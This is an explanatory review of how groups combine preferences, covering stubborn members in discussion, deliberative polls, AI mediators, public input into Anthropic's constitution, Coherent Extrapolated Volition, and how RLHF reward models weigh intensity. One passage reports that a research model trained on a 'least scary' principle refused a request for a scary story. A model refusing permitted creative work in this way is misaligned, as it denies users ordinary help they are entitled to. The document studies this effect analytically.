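If all five flatmates weigh everyone equally and Anna is *r* times as stubborn about noise as each of the others, the group's average position ends at 10*r*/(*r* + 4). The position that minimizes the group's total loss has the same formula, with *w* in place of *r*. So if people hold on to their starting positions in proportion to how much they care, discussion brings the average to the same place as adding up strengths of preference, without anyone having to report a number. But some people are stubborn about things that hardly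 matter to them, and others give way on things that matter a great deal.

The members usually still disagree at the end. With *θ* = 0.8 for Anna and 0.2 for the others, she ends at 9 and they end at 4. The flatmates still need a way to decide, but the discussion has changed what a vote would produce, because the median on the noise scale is now 4 instead of 0. But if the only choice is between the full strict rule and none, the rule still loses four votes to one, because four people remain closer to 0 than to 10.

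If only Anna is attached to her starting position, even slightly, everyone eventually ends at 10. Mild objectors therefore need to hold on to their own views a little to avoid an extreme result. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) cites evidence that groups usually fail to agree because of stubborn members rather than too little discussion.

Discussing one issue can also change members' views on another. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) extends Friedkin and Johnsen's model to several issues. For example, if Ben convinces Carla to give up meat for the sake of the environment, she may warm to Dan's ban on disposable plastic before he argues for it. Members whose causes share a justification can therefore help each other even if they never trade votes.

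All these results assume that people respond to an outlier by moving part of the way towards them. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019) proposes that people instead move to the weighted median of the positions around them. In the flat, the other four put 80% of their weight on 0, so they stay at 0 however long the discussion lasts. Anna stays at 10 if she puts more than half her weight on her own view, and otherwise joins them at 0. An immovable member who can bring the whole group to 10 when people move part of the way may therefore move nobody under the weighted median model.

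It is also unclear how many people are completely immovable. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* assumes 5% in its comparison of models, but notes that no figure is widely accepted.

### Group polarization

After discussion, groups sometimes take a more extreme position than the average of their members' initial views. In 1969, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, while students who were critical of Americans became more critical. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, describes this as a general tendency for groups to move further in the direction their members already leaned.

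If three people start at 6, 7 and 8 on a scale with a neutral point of 5, DeGroot's model gives a consensus between 6 and 8. Under group polarization, the consensus would be above 7, and possibly above 8. When David Schkade, Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein studied punitive damages, mock juries often awarded more than their median member had favored before discussion, and some awarded at least as much as any member had favored.

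Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion moves a group's position. One is that members hear *persuasive arguments* they hadn't thought of. If most people lean one way, most of the new arguments will support that side. The other is *social comparison*. People want others to think well of them, so when they learn where the group stands, they move a little further in the direction it seems to admire. In a 1986 review, the psychologist Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes occur and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect.

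The prediction for the flat depends on the neutral point. The average position on each issue is 2. If the neutral point is 5, the group leans against each rule, and discussion should push the average towards 0. If the neutral point is 0, the group leans slightly towards each rule, and discussion should raise the average.

Either reading can be reasonable. A survey question that runs from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor" has its neutral point in the middle. On the flat's scale, 0 is the status quo of no restriction, so one person wants a restriction and nobody's position is below 0.

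Discussion favors the side with more new arguments, and people who care intensely about an issue have often collected more of them. If the other four each have a different reason for disliking Anna's silence rule, most of the arguments will be against it. But if all four make the same point about having friends over, while Anna has five good arguments about sleep that they haven't heard, discussion favors her.

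The effect of social comparison depends on what kind of flatmate people want to be. Flatmates who admire consideration may each offer to be a little quieter than the rest. If they admire being easygoing instead, each may want to seem the least bothered by noise, and Anna may feel embarrassed about having raised the subject.

Group polarization alone is therefore unlikely to explain how a group like the flat could adopt five strict rules. Polarization strengthens a group's existing leaning, and most members lean against each rule or don't care much about it.

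### What happened in Colorado

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. After discussion, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously.

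This is clear evidence of group polarization among people who broadly agree, but much weaker evidence about groups whose members disagree. The number of groups was also small. In the flat, the nearest equivalent would be five people who all prefer quiet evenings to some degree. After discussion, they might agree on a stricter rule than any of them had planned to propose.

### Deliberative polls

In a *deliberative poll*, a random sample of people receive balanced briefing materials and meet, usually for a weekend. They discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Everyone fills in a confidential questionnaire before and after, and nobody asks the groups to reach a decision.

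Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, pooled data from 21 deliberative polls, in which 5,736 participants met in 372 small groups. The data covered 2,601 cases of a group discussing an issue. The group's average moved away from the midpoint, in the direction it already leaned, in 45.4% of cases, so moderation was slightly more common than polarization. Opinions within the group became more alike in 59.5% of cases.

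Both effects were tiny. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average group moved about 0.2 points towards the midpoint, and the standard deviation of opinions within it fell by about 0.1. Individual answers changed by about 2 points on average, but most of these changes cancelled out.

The best evidence on people with extreme positions comes from "America in One Room", a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) compared 523 registered voters who took part with a control group of 844 who only answered the questions, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* The participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. On 26 of these, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme members.

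After the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. On all 26, the participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved inward on average. The table shows four of the proposals:

| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Democrats who started at their party's end | Republicans who started at their party's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 0 → 0.7 | 10 → 6.5 |
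| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 10 → 9.8 | 0 → 3.7 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 10 → 7.2 | 0 → 1.0 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 10 → 4.6 | 0 → 0.4 |

People who start at 0 or 10 can only stay there or move inward, so some of this movement would occur even if they answered carelessly. But the control group's answers hardly changed, and the difference between the two samples was statistically significant for the extreme members on all 26 proposals, which helps to rule out carelessness as the whole explanation. So most people with an extreme position can be moved, at least when nobody asks them to give anything up.

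But the parties can move closer together while the group as a whole moves away from the middle. On each proposal in the table, both parties moved in the same direction. Support for the savings bond fell so far among Democrats that the combined average of the two parties went from about the midpoint to below 3. Simple averaging between the two sides wouldn't produce this drop. The participants had apparently learned something that counted against the proposal for both parties, such as its cost.

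Fishkin and colleagues also report that some of the effects faded, though differences in how people intended to vote were still large more than a year later.

### What moderators, briefings and mixed groups change

Sunstein (2000) accepted that groups in deliberative polls don't systematically polarize and attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive materials on each issue. Luskin and colleagues point to further differences in what organizers ask groups to do, whether people state their positions during the discussion, and how participants are brought together.

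Whether a group has to produce a joint answer matters most for its single-issue members. In a deliberative poll, each member fills in her own questionnaire, so she has no reason to hold out, because nobody else's answer depends on hers. If the group has to issue a joint statement, a member who won't move can delay it until the others give way. So the evidence that people with extreme positions soften in deliberative polls may not carry over to groups that need everyone's agreement.

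Confidential questionnaires also weaken social comparison, whereas a show of hands lets everyone see where the majority is and makes it awkward to differ. In the flat, an early show of hands would probably hurt Anna, since it would reveal four people against her. It could also make it harder for her to change her position, because she would then have to back down in public.

Balanced briefing materials change which arguments a group hears. On a topic where nearly everyone agrees, an ordinary discussion may produce ten arguments for one side and one for the other, whereas a balanced briefing gives both sides similar space. In the flat, this would help Anna's rule if the other four would otherwise do most of the talking, and hurt it if only she has come prepared. Balance doesn't guarantee a moderate result, because one side's arguments can be better.

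Moderators try to make sure that everyone speaks and nobody dominates. Luskin and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards the starting views of men or of members with more education or income. They did so in only 45% to 49% of cases, so these members didn't generally pull the others towards them. But this comparison doesn't measure the influence of stubborn members, who may be neither socially advantaged nor talkative.

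Random sampling and assignment mix people who would rarely meet otherwise. They also break up issue publics, the groups of people who care strongly about the same issue. If 5% of the population champions a cause, about half of all randomly chosen groups of 13 will have no champion for it, and most of the others will have only one or two. A group recruited through campaign organizations could have a champion for every cause.

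Even then, a mixed group isn't always balanced on each issue. The flatmates want five different things, but on any one issue four of them broadly agree and one doesn't. Without a briefing or a moderator, each discussion could resemble the ones in Colorado, but with one dissenter.

### Whether discussion makes preferences easier to combine

Discussion might help a group even if it produces no agreement. Majority cycles can't occur when preferences on a scale are single-peaked. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion brings groups closer to single-peaked preferences.

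In energy policy, for example, people who learn that coal is cheap but dirty, that natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and that wind is the cleanest and most expensive of the three can place them all on one scale. They may still disagree about which is best, but those who prefer wind will now tend to rank gas above coal.

List and colleagues measured the share of people whose rankings fit a single ordering of the options, using whichever ordering fit the most people. Across 13 issues in nine deliberative polls, this share rose by 0.10 on average. It rose by 0.14 on issues that had received little public attention and didn't rise on the three most prominent ones, which included the future of the British monarchy. Participants who knew more at the end showed a larger increase (0.15, compared with 0.05 for the rest), which suggests that they were learning and not just copying politicians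 they liked.

With discussion, agreement on the best option rose in only four of the 13 cases and fell slightly on average, so discussion mostly clarified what people disagreed about. In eight cases, it also changed which option would beat each of the others in a majority vote. A group may well choose differently if it votes before talking rather than afterwards.

This finding helps less with the flat's problem. Everyone's preferences about noise are already single-peaked, as are their preferences about meat. The cycles arise when members vote on combinations of several issues, which the study didn't cover.

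Discussion could help if the flatmates saw the five questions as a single question of general strictness, on which they all want about 4.3 at *w* = 3. But the agreement would last only as long as they kept seeing them that way. Anna, Ben and Carla could together set their own three scales to 6 and the other two to 0, which would cut each one's loss from about 171 to 120.

### AI mediators

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how much each member would endorse each draft. A simulated vote picks the winner. The members then critique the winning statement, and the system revises it.

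*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, so they used much weaker language models than those available in 2026. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards.

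In the experiments reported in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the AI mediator's first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, it gave the minority more than its proportional share. One possible reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. If so, a single-issue member could gain influence by objecting at greater length, though the experiments weren't designed to test this.

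An average across many groups doesn't protect the minority in any particular one. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) therefore argues that a mediator should guarantee minorities some influence in every possible group. It proposes a voting rule, similar to the proportional veto, that lets minorities avoid the statements they disagree with most.

Later work has also asked whether people want an AI mediator and what it should aim for. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. The survey didn't show them any AI-written statements, so they might feel differently after trying an AI mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should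 be steered towards consensus.

That objection is especially relevant to single-issue members, because a statement can win broad approval by being vague. All five flatmates could endorse "we will be considerate about noise in the evenings" while Anna takes it to mean silence after eight and Ben, no trumpet after midnight. Approval of a statement is good evidence that a group has settled an issue only if the statement specifies what the group will do.

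*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because even with an AI mediator, participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The designers partly decide how firmly each representative holds to its person's starting position. The models of mutual influence suggest that if each representative never gave way on its person's main issue but was flexible about everything else, a long enough exchange could bring the group to the extreme on every issue.

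### Groups whose members are extreme on different issues

None of these studies tested groups whose members were each extreme on a different issue. Members of the Colorado groups broadly agreed with each other. Deliberative polls use random samples, and the Habermas Machine experiments compared a majority and a minority on one question at a time.

"America in One Room" gives some idea of how much its participants differed from the flatmates. Of the 298 Democrats and Republicans, 31 gave no extreme answers on the 26 polarized proposals, 73 gave one to five, and 194 gave six or more. Most were therefore extreme on many issues at once, although extreme answers were most common on these proposals. The ratings also don't show which proposals people cared about most.

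Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people according to the issue they would sacrifice the most for, then forming groups of five people with different causes. Some groups would have to agree on a joint position on all five issues, while others would only talk. Everyone would report their position privately before and after. If the joint positions were near 10 while most private answers stayed near 0, most of the members would have given way without being persuaded.

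## Drawing up written principles for AI systems from public input

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Without meeting, the participants proposed statements and voted on each other's.

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called *Constitutional AI*. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains that one AI model compares pairs of answers using a written list of principles, called the constitution, and that its judgments guide the training. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's constitution, and the 2023 exercise tested what would happen if the public wrote it instead.

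### How the 2023 exercise worked

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter produced many off-topic statements.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The organizers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after voting on at least 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfill, such as keeping the model up to date with the news. This left 275 statements.

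Polis places people who vote alike near each other on a map and then divides the map into opinion groups. In this case it found two. Each statement's score, called *group-aware consensus*, is

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that does, which makes it hard for a large group to outvote a small one. If 90% of each group agrees, the statement scores 0.81. If everyone in one group agrees but only half of the other does, it scores 0.5, even though three-quarters of all participants agree when the groups are equally large.

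Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. The cutoff of 0.723 resulted from this count and was not chosen in advance. It was above the median score of 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements were included.

They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 resulting principles. Most are very general instructions to choose responses that are honest, fair, helpful or friendly.

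To test the list, Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. Both were research models, and Caputo notes that Claude initially kept the constitution Anthropic wrote.

### What the filter does to a strict rule

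Suppose one participant in five in each opinion group strongly wants the chatbot never to discuss alcohol. If everyone else mildly disagrees, the rule scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which equals the lowest score of any statement in the 2023 exercise. It gets the same score if everyone else passes, because a pass doesn't count as agreement. The filter therefore can't distinguish a rule that four in five people oppose from one that nobody opposes.

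The full set of rules always benefits indifferent flatmates but benefits mild objectors only when *b* is above 4. No rules pass the filter in either case.

The organizers could have counted only the people who took a side. If the flatmates were indifferent to each other's rules, all five rules would then pass with 100% agreement. But this would also admit any statement that a few people liked and nobody else understood.

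A strict rule can't pass just because its supporters all belong to the same opinion group. Its score can't exceed the lower of the two groups' shares of agreement, which can't exceed the share of all participants who agree. At the 2023 cutoff, a statement therefore needs the support of at least 72.3% of participants. This also blocks strict rules supported by smaller majorities, which issue-by-issue majority voting would adopt.

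A minority can use the same threshold to keep a popular statement out. The table shows roughly how many dissenters this takes if everyone else agrees with the statement:

| Where the dissenters are | Share of all participants needed to block |
|---|---|
| In both groups, in equal proportion | 15% |
| All in one of two equally large groups | 14% |
| All in a group that makes up 20% of participants | 5.5% |

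A minority of 5% or 6% can block a statement only if its members make up much of a small opinion group. Polis forms groups from people who vote alike on many statements, but a single-issue voter may differ from everyone else on only one. If 5% of each group fiercely opposes a principle and everyone else accepts it, the principle scores 0.90 and gets in easily. The method is much better at protecting people who differ from the rest on many questions than people who differ on one.

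The number of groups also affects the score, because each additional group adds another share to the multiplication. A statement that 90% of every group accepts would score 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five.

Huang and colleagues conclude that participants mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave. For the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by about 75 percentage points. But the gap would be the same if 87.5% of people mildly agreed and 12.5% were fiercely opposed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every principle the same weight, although some probably matter more to people than others.

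Merging similar statements prevented participants who cared intensely about an idea from giving it extra weight by submitting it in many different wordings. It also removed a rough sign of how many people cared enough to write about the idea. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier account of the exercise, reports that the team debated merging and wasn't sure it had made the right choice. Keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion more faithfully.

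### Whether the filter favored one group

The published results mostly support describing the exercise as a search for consensus across groups, though people have also described it as leaving out one group's values. Every statement that reached the cutoff had the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group, so the constitution contains nothing that either group rejected.

The failed statements also came from both sides. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual rights, and another individual liberty above collective welfare. According to Anthropic, both failed because the two groups disagreed about them.

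The organizers' own starting statements provide another check. They had marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, and seven of these have no close counterpart among the final 75 principles. Two of the seven are the statements about the common good and individual liberty. The others asked the AI to:

- prioritize the needs of marginalized communities;
- correct historical injustices;
- respect non-Western perspectives;
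- protect free speech even when the content is offensive;
- support democracy.

Only the statement against endorsing conspiracy theories has a close match. The failures include causes typical of both the left and the right, so the filter seems to have removed whatever divided people, regardless of side.

Each group could still complain that the constitution leaves out the values that set it apart. The loss may also have been unequal, though the votes can't show whether it was. If one group cared intensely about free speech and the other cared only mildly about historical injustices, dropping both statements would hurt the first group more.

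Anthropic also compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of different political groups. Both models, including the one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, resembled liberals slightly more than conservatives, so the public filter probably wasn't the cause.

*Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that technologists who hope to save democracy with AI, including the makers of Polis, also promote a particular idea of what democracy is. The 2023 exercise left out divisive statements, which is a success if the purpose of democracy is to find common ground. But if democracy is meant to settle disputes, the exercise left the hardest ones for someone else to decide.

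### How mild principles become strict

One of the 75 principles in the public constitution is "Choose the response that is least scary." When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution refused, while the other model told one. The people who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may not have wanted it to refuse requests for scary stories.

The rewording may have contributed to this. A template that asks for the "most" or "least" of something removes the limit from a moderate position. In the graded version of the flat example, suppose Anna wants 10 on the noise scale and the others each want 2. All five could agree that the flat should be quiet in the evenings. If someone rewrites this as "choose the quietest option", the result is 10, the strict rule that only Anna wanted.

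This is less likely when a principle conflicts with another one. For example, the public constitution includes one principle favoring responses that follow the conversation "without filter" and another favoring responses that avoid promoting hate speech. Huang and colleagues left the model to balance such principles and note that these trade-offs need much more human input.

General wording also leaves the model a lot of room for interpretation. Caputo suggests that an AI model may apply principles more consistently than human reviewers would, but may rely on the core meaning of the words and miss unusual cases that varied human readers would raise. Single-issue members often read the words in unusual ways. Anna, for example, takes a vague promise to be considerate to mean silence after eight.

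Huang and colleagues recommend asking people to judge specific examples of AI behavior as well as general principles. Caputo describes an OpenAI-funded project at the University of Washington that uses experts' judgments of particular cases to guide models. Specific cases would reveal more disagreement, so fewer would pass a consensus filter, but people would better understand what they were agreeing to.

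### Later ways of collecting principles

OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the company's decision to fund experiments with democratic input. In 2025, as part of its collective alignment work, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people to rank possible answers to difficult questions and compared their views with the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The CoVal data, which Dong and colleagues used to test their veto rules, come from this line of research.

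Letting people mark answers as unacceptable, as in those data, distinguishes an answer that someone merely ranks last from one they can't accept. But people give up nothing by marking an answer, so they don't have to choose which objections matter most to them.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* lets any group write a constitution for an open-source model, using the same group-aware score as the 2023 exercise. A single-issue group that wants a chatbot never to discuss alcohol could have its own without affecting anyone else, whereas the flatmates have to share one set of rules. Having a separate model doesn't help a group whose cause concerns how other people's chatbots behave.

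*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that starts with what people write in their own words, both their reasons for preferring one AI answer to another and their survey responses about what values AI should follow. A language model breaks each text into separate principles. The method then groups similar principles, and a language model summarizes each group.

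People's reasons for a preference can differ from what an observer would guess. In one example, a user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and an annotator chose the longer of two AI requests for clarification. A model given only this choice might infer that people like detail, but the annotator's stated reason was that the shorter one sounded dismissive.

For the survey responses, Bell and colleagues group principles to represent different values in proportion to how often people express them. They expect each group to represent at least three principles, so a fairly rare cause can get its own principle at this stage. But the method then ranks these principles by how close they are to the center of all the responses, as a rough sign of consensus, and keeps the top ones. This probably removes most unusual strict rules.

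The summaries are also likely to lose information about intensity. If one person writes that privacy matters more to her than anything else and another mentions privacy in passing, both comments probably end up as "AI should protect privacy."

Bell and colleagues then asked people to compare the finished constitution with one that a similar method had inferred from preferences alone. People preferred the new one, both for their own use and for governing AI in general. Judging a whole constitution can give a different result from judging each principle, just as the flatmates at *b* = 6 would accept all five strict rules together but none alone. But participants only chose between two lists, and someone can prefer one list while strongly objecting to a principle in it.

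*Generative social choice*, which Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed in 2023, produces a short list of statements that represents a population's opinions. A language model writes new statements and predicts how much each person would agree with them. If the list has five places, any fifth of the population who all strongly support the same statement have a claim to one place.

Each flatmate is a fifth of the flat, so a five-place list could contain all five strict rules, whatever the value of *b*. Such a list would accurately describe what the flatmates want, but adopting it as house rules would leave everyone with −1 at *b* = 3. A procedure that represents opinions fairly can therefore be a poor way to choose rules that everyone has to follow.

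Choosing a list of principles also resembles electing a committee, with principles in place of candidates. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) connects decisions in AI development to established voting problems, including *multi-winner voting*, in which a group fills several places. Suppose that 60 people approve only of one set of principles, 40 approve only of another, and the constitution has ten places. Proportional approval voting, which gives less weight to each additional chosen principle that the same voter approves of, selects six principles from the first set and four from the second. Group-aware consensus would give all ten a score of 0 if the two sets of people formed the two opinion groups.

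A constitution drawn up from public input may contradict itself. It could require an AI system to put both the common good and individual liberty first, leaving the system to decide between them.

Whether strict rules get into the constitution can depend on how many places it has. If it has ten places and everyone approves of ten principles, those ten fill it. With fifteen places, all five of the flatmates' strict rules could get in as well. The approvals don't show whether the other four members are indifferent to a rule or mildly opposed to it.

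| Method | What people provide | Is intensity recorded? | What the procedure judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 public constitution | Agree, disagree or pass | No | Each statement separately |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings of answers, with some marked unacceptable | Partly | Answers to one question at a time |
| Grounded Constitutional AI | Written reasons and values | Only if people mention it, and the summaries may lose it | Each principle separately; people then compare whole lists |
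| Generative social choice | Opinions and ratings of statements | Strength of agreement, but no trade-offs between issues | How well the whole list represents people |
| Multi-winner voting with approvals | Approval of principles | No | How well the whole list represents people |

None of these methods includes a question about what people would give up on one principle to get another. Organizers could add one by giving each participant a fixed number of votes to divide among the principles, though some participants might then put too many on their own cause.

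The organizers' choice of topic can also exclude a single-issue member. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the first collective decision should be whether to use AI for a given purpose at all. The 2023 exercise asked people to help choose rules for a chatbot, so someone whose one strong wish was that nobody build it could only vote on how it should behave. Bachmann and colleagues also suggest that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at some stages, and that the public should help decide the weights. This could give more influence to people with more at stake, but it would still treat everyone in a group as if they cared equally.

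### Drawing values from all of humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a far more ambitious way to choose values for a future AI system much more capable than people. The system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in Yudkowsky's sense Fred wants box B.

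The system would predict such wishes for everyone and act where they agree strongly enough. Unlike a majority vote, it would take into account how strong and how muddled people's wishes are. A wish is muddled to the extent that it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

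He gives no formula. If the system added up the strengths of people's preferences, members of the 10% would have to care more than six times as much, on average, as members of the 60% to counter the majority. If muddle halved the weight of the majority's wishes, caring more than three times as much would be enough. Even then, the system may just leave the matter alone rather than give the 10% what they want.

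Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The system needs less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than a wide one, but more agreement to steer towards a narrow range than a wide one. This suggests that strict rules would need a lot of agreement. A ban on playing the trumpet at midnight rules out very few ways to spend an evening, while complete silence after eight rules out most of them. All five strict rules together would leave only a narrow range of ways to live in the flat, so they should require the most agreement.

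People's extrapolated wishes could also differ from their current ones. If Ben opposes meat because of a mistaken belief about health, his wish might disappear if he knew more. If the others ignore Anna's rule because they don't realize how badly she sleeps, they might come to support it. Nobody could check these predictions just by asking the people concerned. Yudkowsky warns against treating friends like this, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too eager to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer. Yudkowsky also wants an early version of the system to stop or ask its programmers for help when people's wishes are too chaotic to predict.

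Even with perfect predictions, the system would need a rule for combining conflicting wishes. If it followed the majority, a 51% majority that barely cared could oppress everyone else. Majorities can already do this, but they seldom act on their weakest preferences. People who would slightly prefer a small sect to give up its rituals don't usually campaign for a ban, but a powerful AI system could carry out their wish without their having to do anything.

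Adding up strengths of preference protects the sect only if its members care enough. Suppose each of 1,000 members opposes a ban with a strength of 1,000 units, while 8 billion other people each favor it with a strength of a thousandth of a unit. Opposition would total 1 million units and support 8 million, so the system would impose the ban.

Another approach gives each person a delegate in an imaginary parliament and has the delegates bargain. In one version, if they can't agree, a delegate chosen by lot decides everything. This gives an advantage to people who want to hurt others, but not to people who only want to be left alone. In the flat at *b* = 6, each member can normally expect 0.4 from such a lottery. Suppose that Ella's delegate, if chosen, would impose a loss of 100 on each of the others. Their expected result falls to −19.4, so they would accept a deal in which she makes each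 of them 19 worse off. She doesn't have to make a threat, because the others' delegates already know what she would do.

A large population doesn't necessarily solve this. If 1% of people would each use a win to impose a loss of 10,000 on every other person, the lottery still gives the others an expected loss of about 100 each. A winner could do more harm with a more powerful AI system.

One remedy is to count only people's wishes about their own lives, as Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences would suggest. That would exclude both Ella's wish to hurt the others and Ben's wish that they stop eating meat. Another is to keep the status quo when bargaining fails, so that Ella can't use the lottery to frighten the others. Like any unanimity rule, though, this can protect existing injustices.

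## Training AI systems on pairwise choices

Developers also teach AI systems values without writing principles. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better and train the system on the choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this training as a way of combining preferences.

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers train a separate *reward model* to score answers so that the ones people choose tend to score higher. They then adjust the AI system to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. The method combines everyone's choices into one set of scores and treats disagreement as noise around a single right answer.

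### How intensity enters a choice

Nobody in this process says how much they care. The reward model infers it from consistency, using the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person chooses an answer with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*u*))

where *u* is the answer's advantage to that person. At *u* = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at *u* = 1 the person picks the better answer 73.1% of the time.

Suppose a chatbot advises the flat, and the flatmates choose between an answer recommending silence after eight and one recommending no rule. If Anna gains *b* = 6 from the rule, she picks silence 99.8% of the time. The other four each lose 1 from the rule, so they each pick it 26.9% of the time. Across all five flatmates, the rule is picked 41% of the time, so it loses even though it would raise the flat's total welfare by 2.

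Greater intensity hardly raises the pooled rate, because Anna can't choose her rule more than 100% of the time. The rate stays below 42% however large *b* is, and it would take about four million comparisons to tell *b* = 6 from *b* = 1,000.

If the opponents lose only 0.1 each, they pick the rule 47.5% of the time. The pooled rate is then 58%, and the rule wins. Intensity therefore counts, but only up to a ceiling, and the ceiling matters more when the opposition is stronger. If each opponent loses *c*, even supporters who always choose their rule can win only if their share of the group, *s*, satisfies

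*s* + (1 − *s*)/(1 + e^*c*) > ½

| Loss to each opponent | Share of supporters needed, however intense they are |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 19.7% |
| 1 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 47.5% |

The result also depends on how closely the consistency of people's choices follows the intensity of their preferences. If people were less decisive, so that every gain and loss had a tenth of its effect on their choices, the silence rule would get 50.9% at *b* = 6 and 49.5% at *b* = 3. Both results match the decisions reached by adding up strengths of preference. Hesitant choices therefore reveal more about intensity than firm ones do. But hesitation and carelessness are indistinguishable in the model, so if Anna rushes through the questions, her answers look like those of someone who doesn't mind noise.

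### From single rules to packages

At *b* = 6, each flatmate gains 2 from the five rules together and would choose them over no rules 88% of the time. But suppose the reward model is trained only on comparisons between one rule and none, and scores a package by adding up the scores of its rules. Each rule loses its comparison by 59% to 41%, so each lowers the package's score. The model then predicts that people will choose all five rules over none only 15% of the time. Rejecting the package on that basis would cause the same unanimous regret as separate majority votes.

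Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Luise Ge and others about reward models that score an answer by adding up its features. Even when trained on everyone's choice between every pair of answers, such a model can rank one answer above another that everybody prefers.

This mistake doesn't arise when a reward model can give every answer its own score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training such a model on people's pooled choices ranks answers by *Borda count*. In an ordinary Borda count, each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it. Here, an answer's Borda score is how often people choose it over another answer drawn at random from those used in the comparisons.

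Training adjusts each answer's score until the win rate the model predicts for that answer against a random rival equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

If the flatmates compare all 32 packages equally often, the Borda scores are:

| Rules in the package | *b* = 3 | *b* = 6 |
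|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 43.6% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 47.6% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 42.6% | 56.4% |

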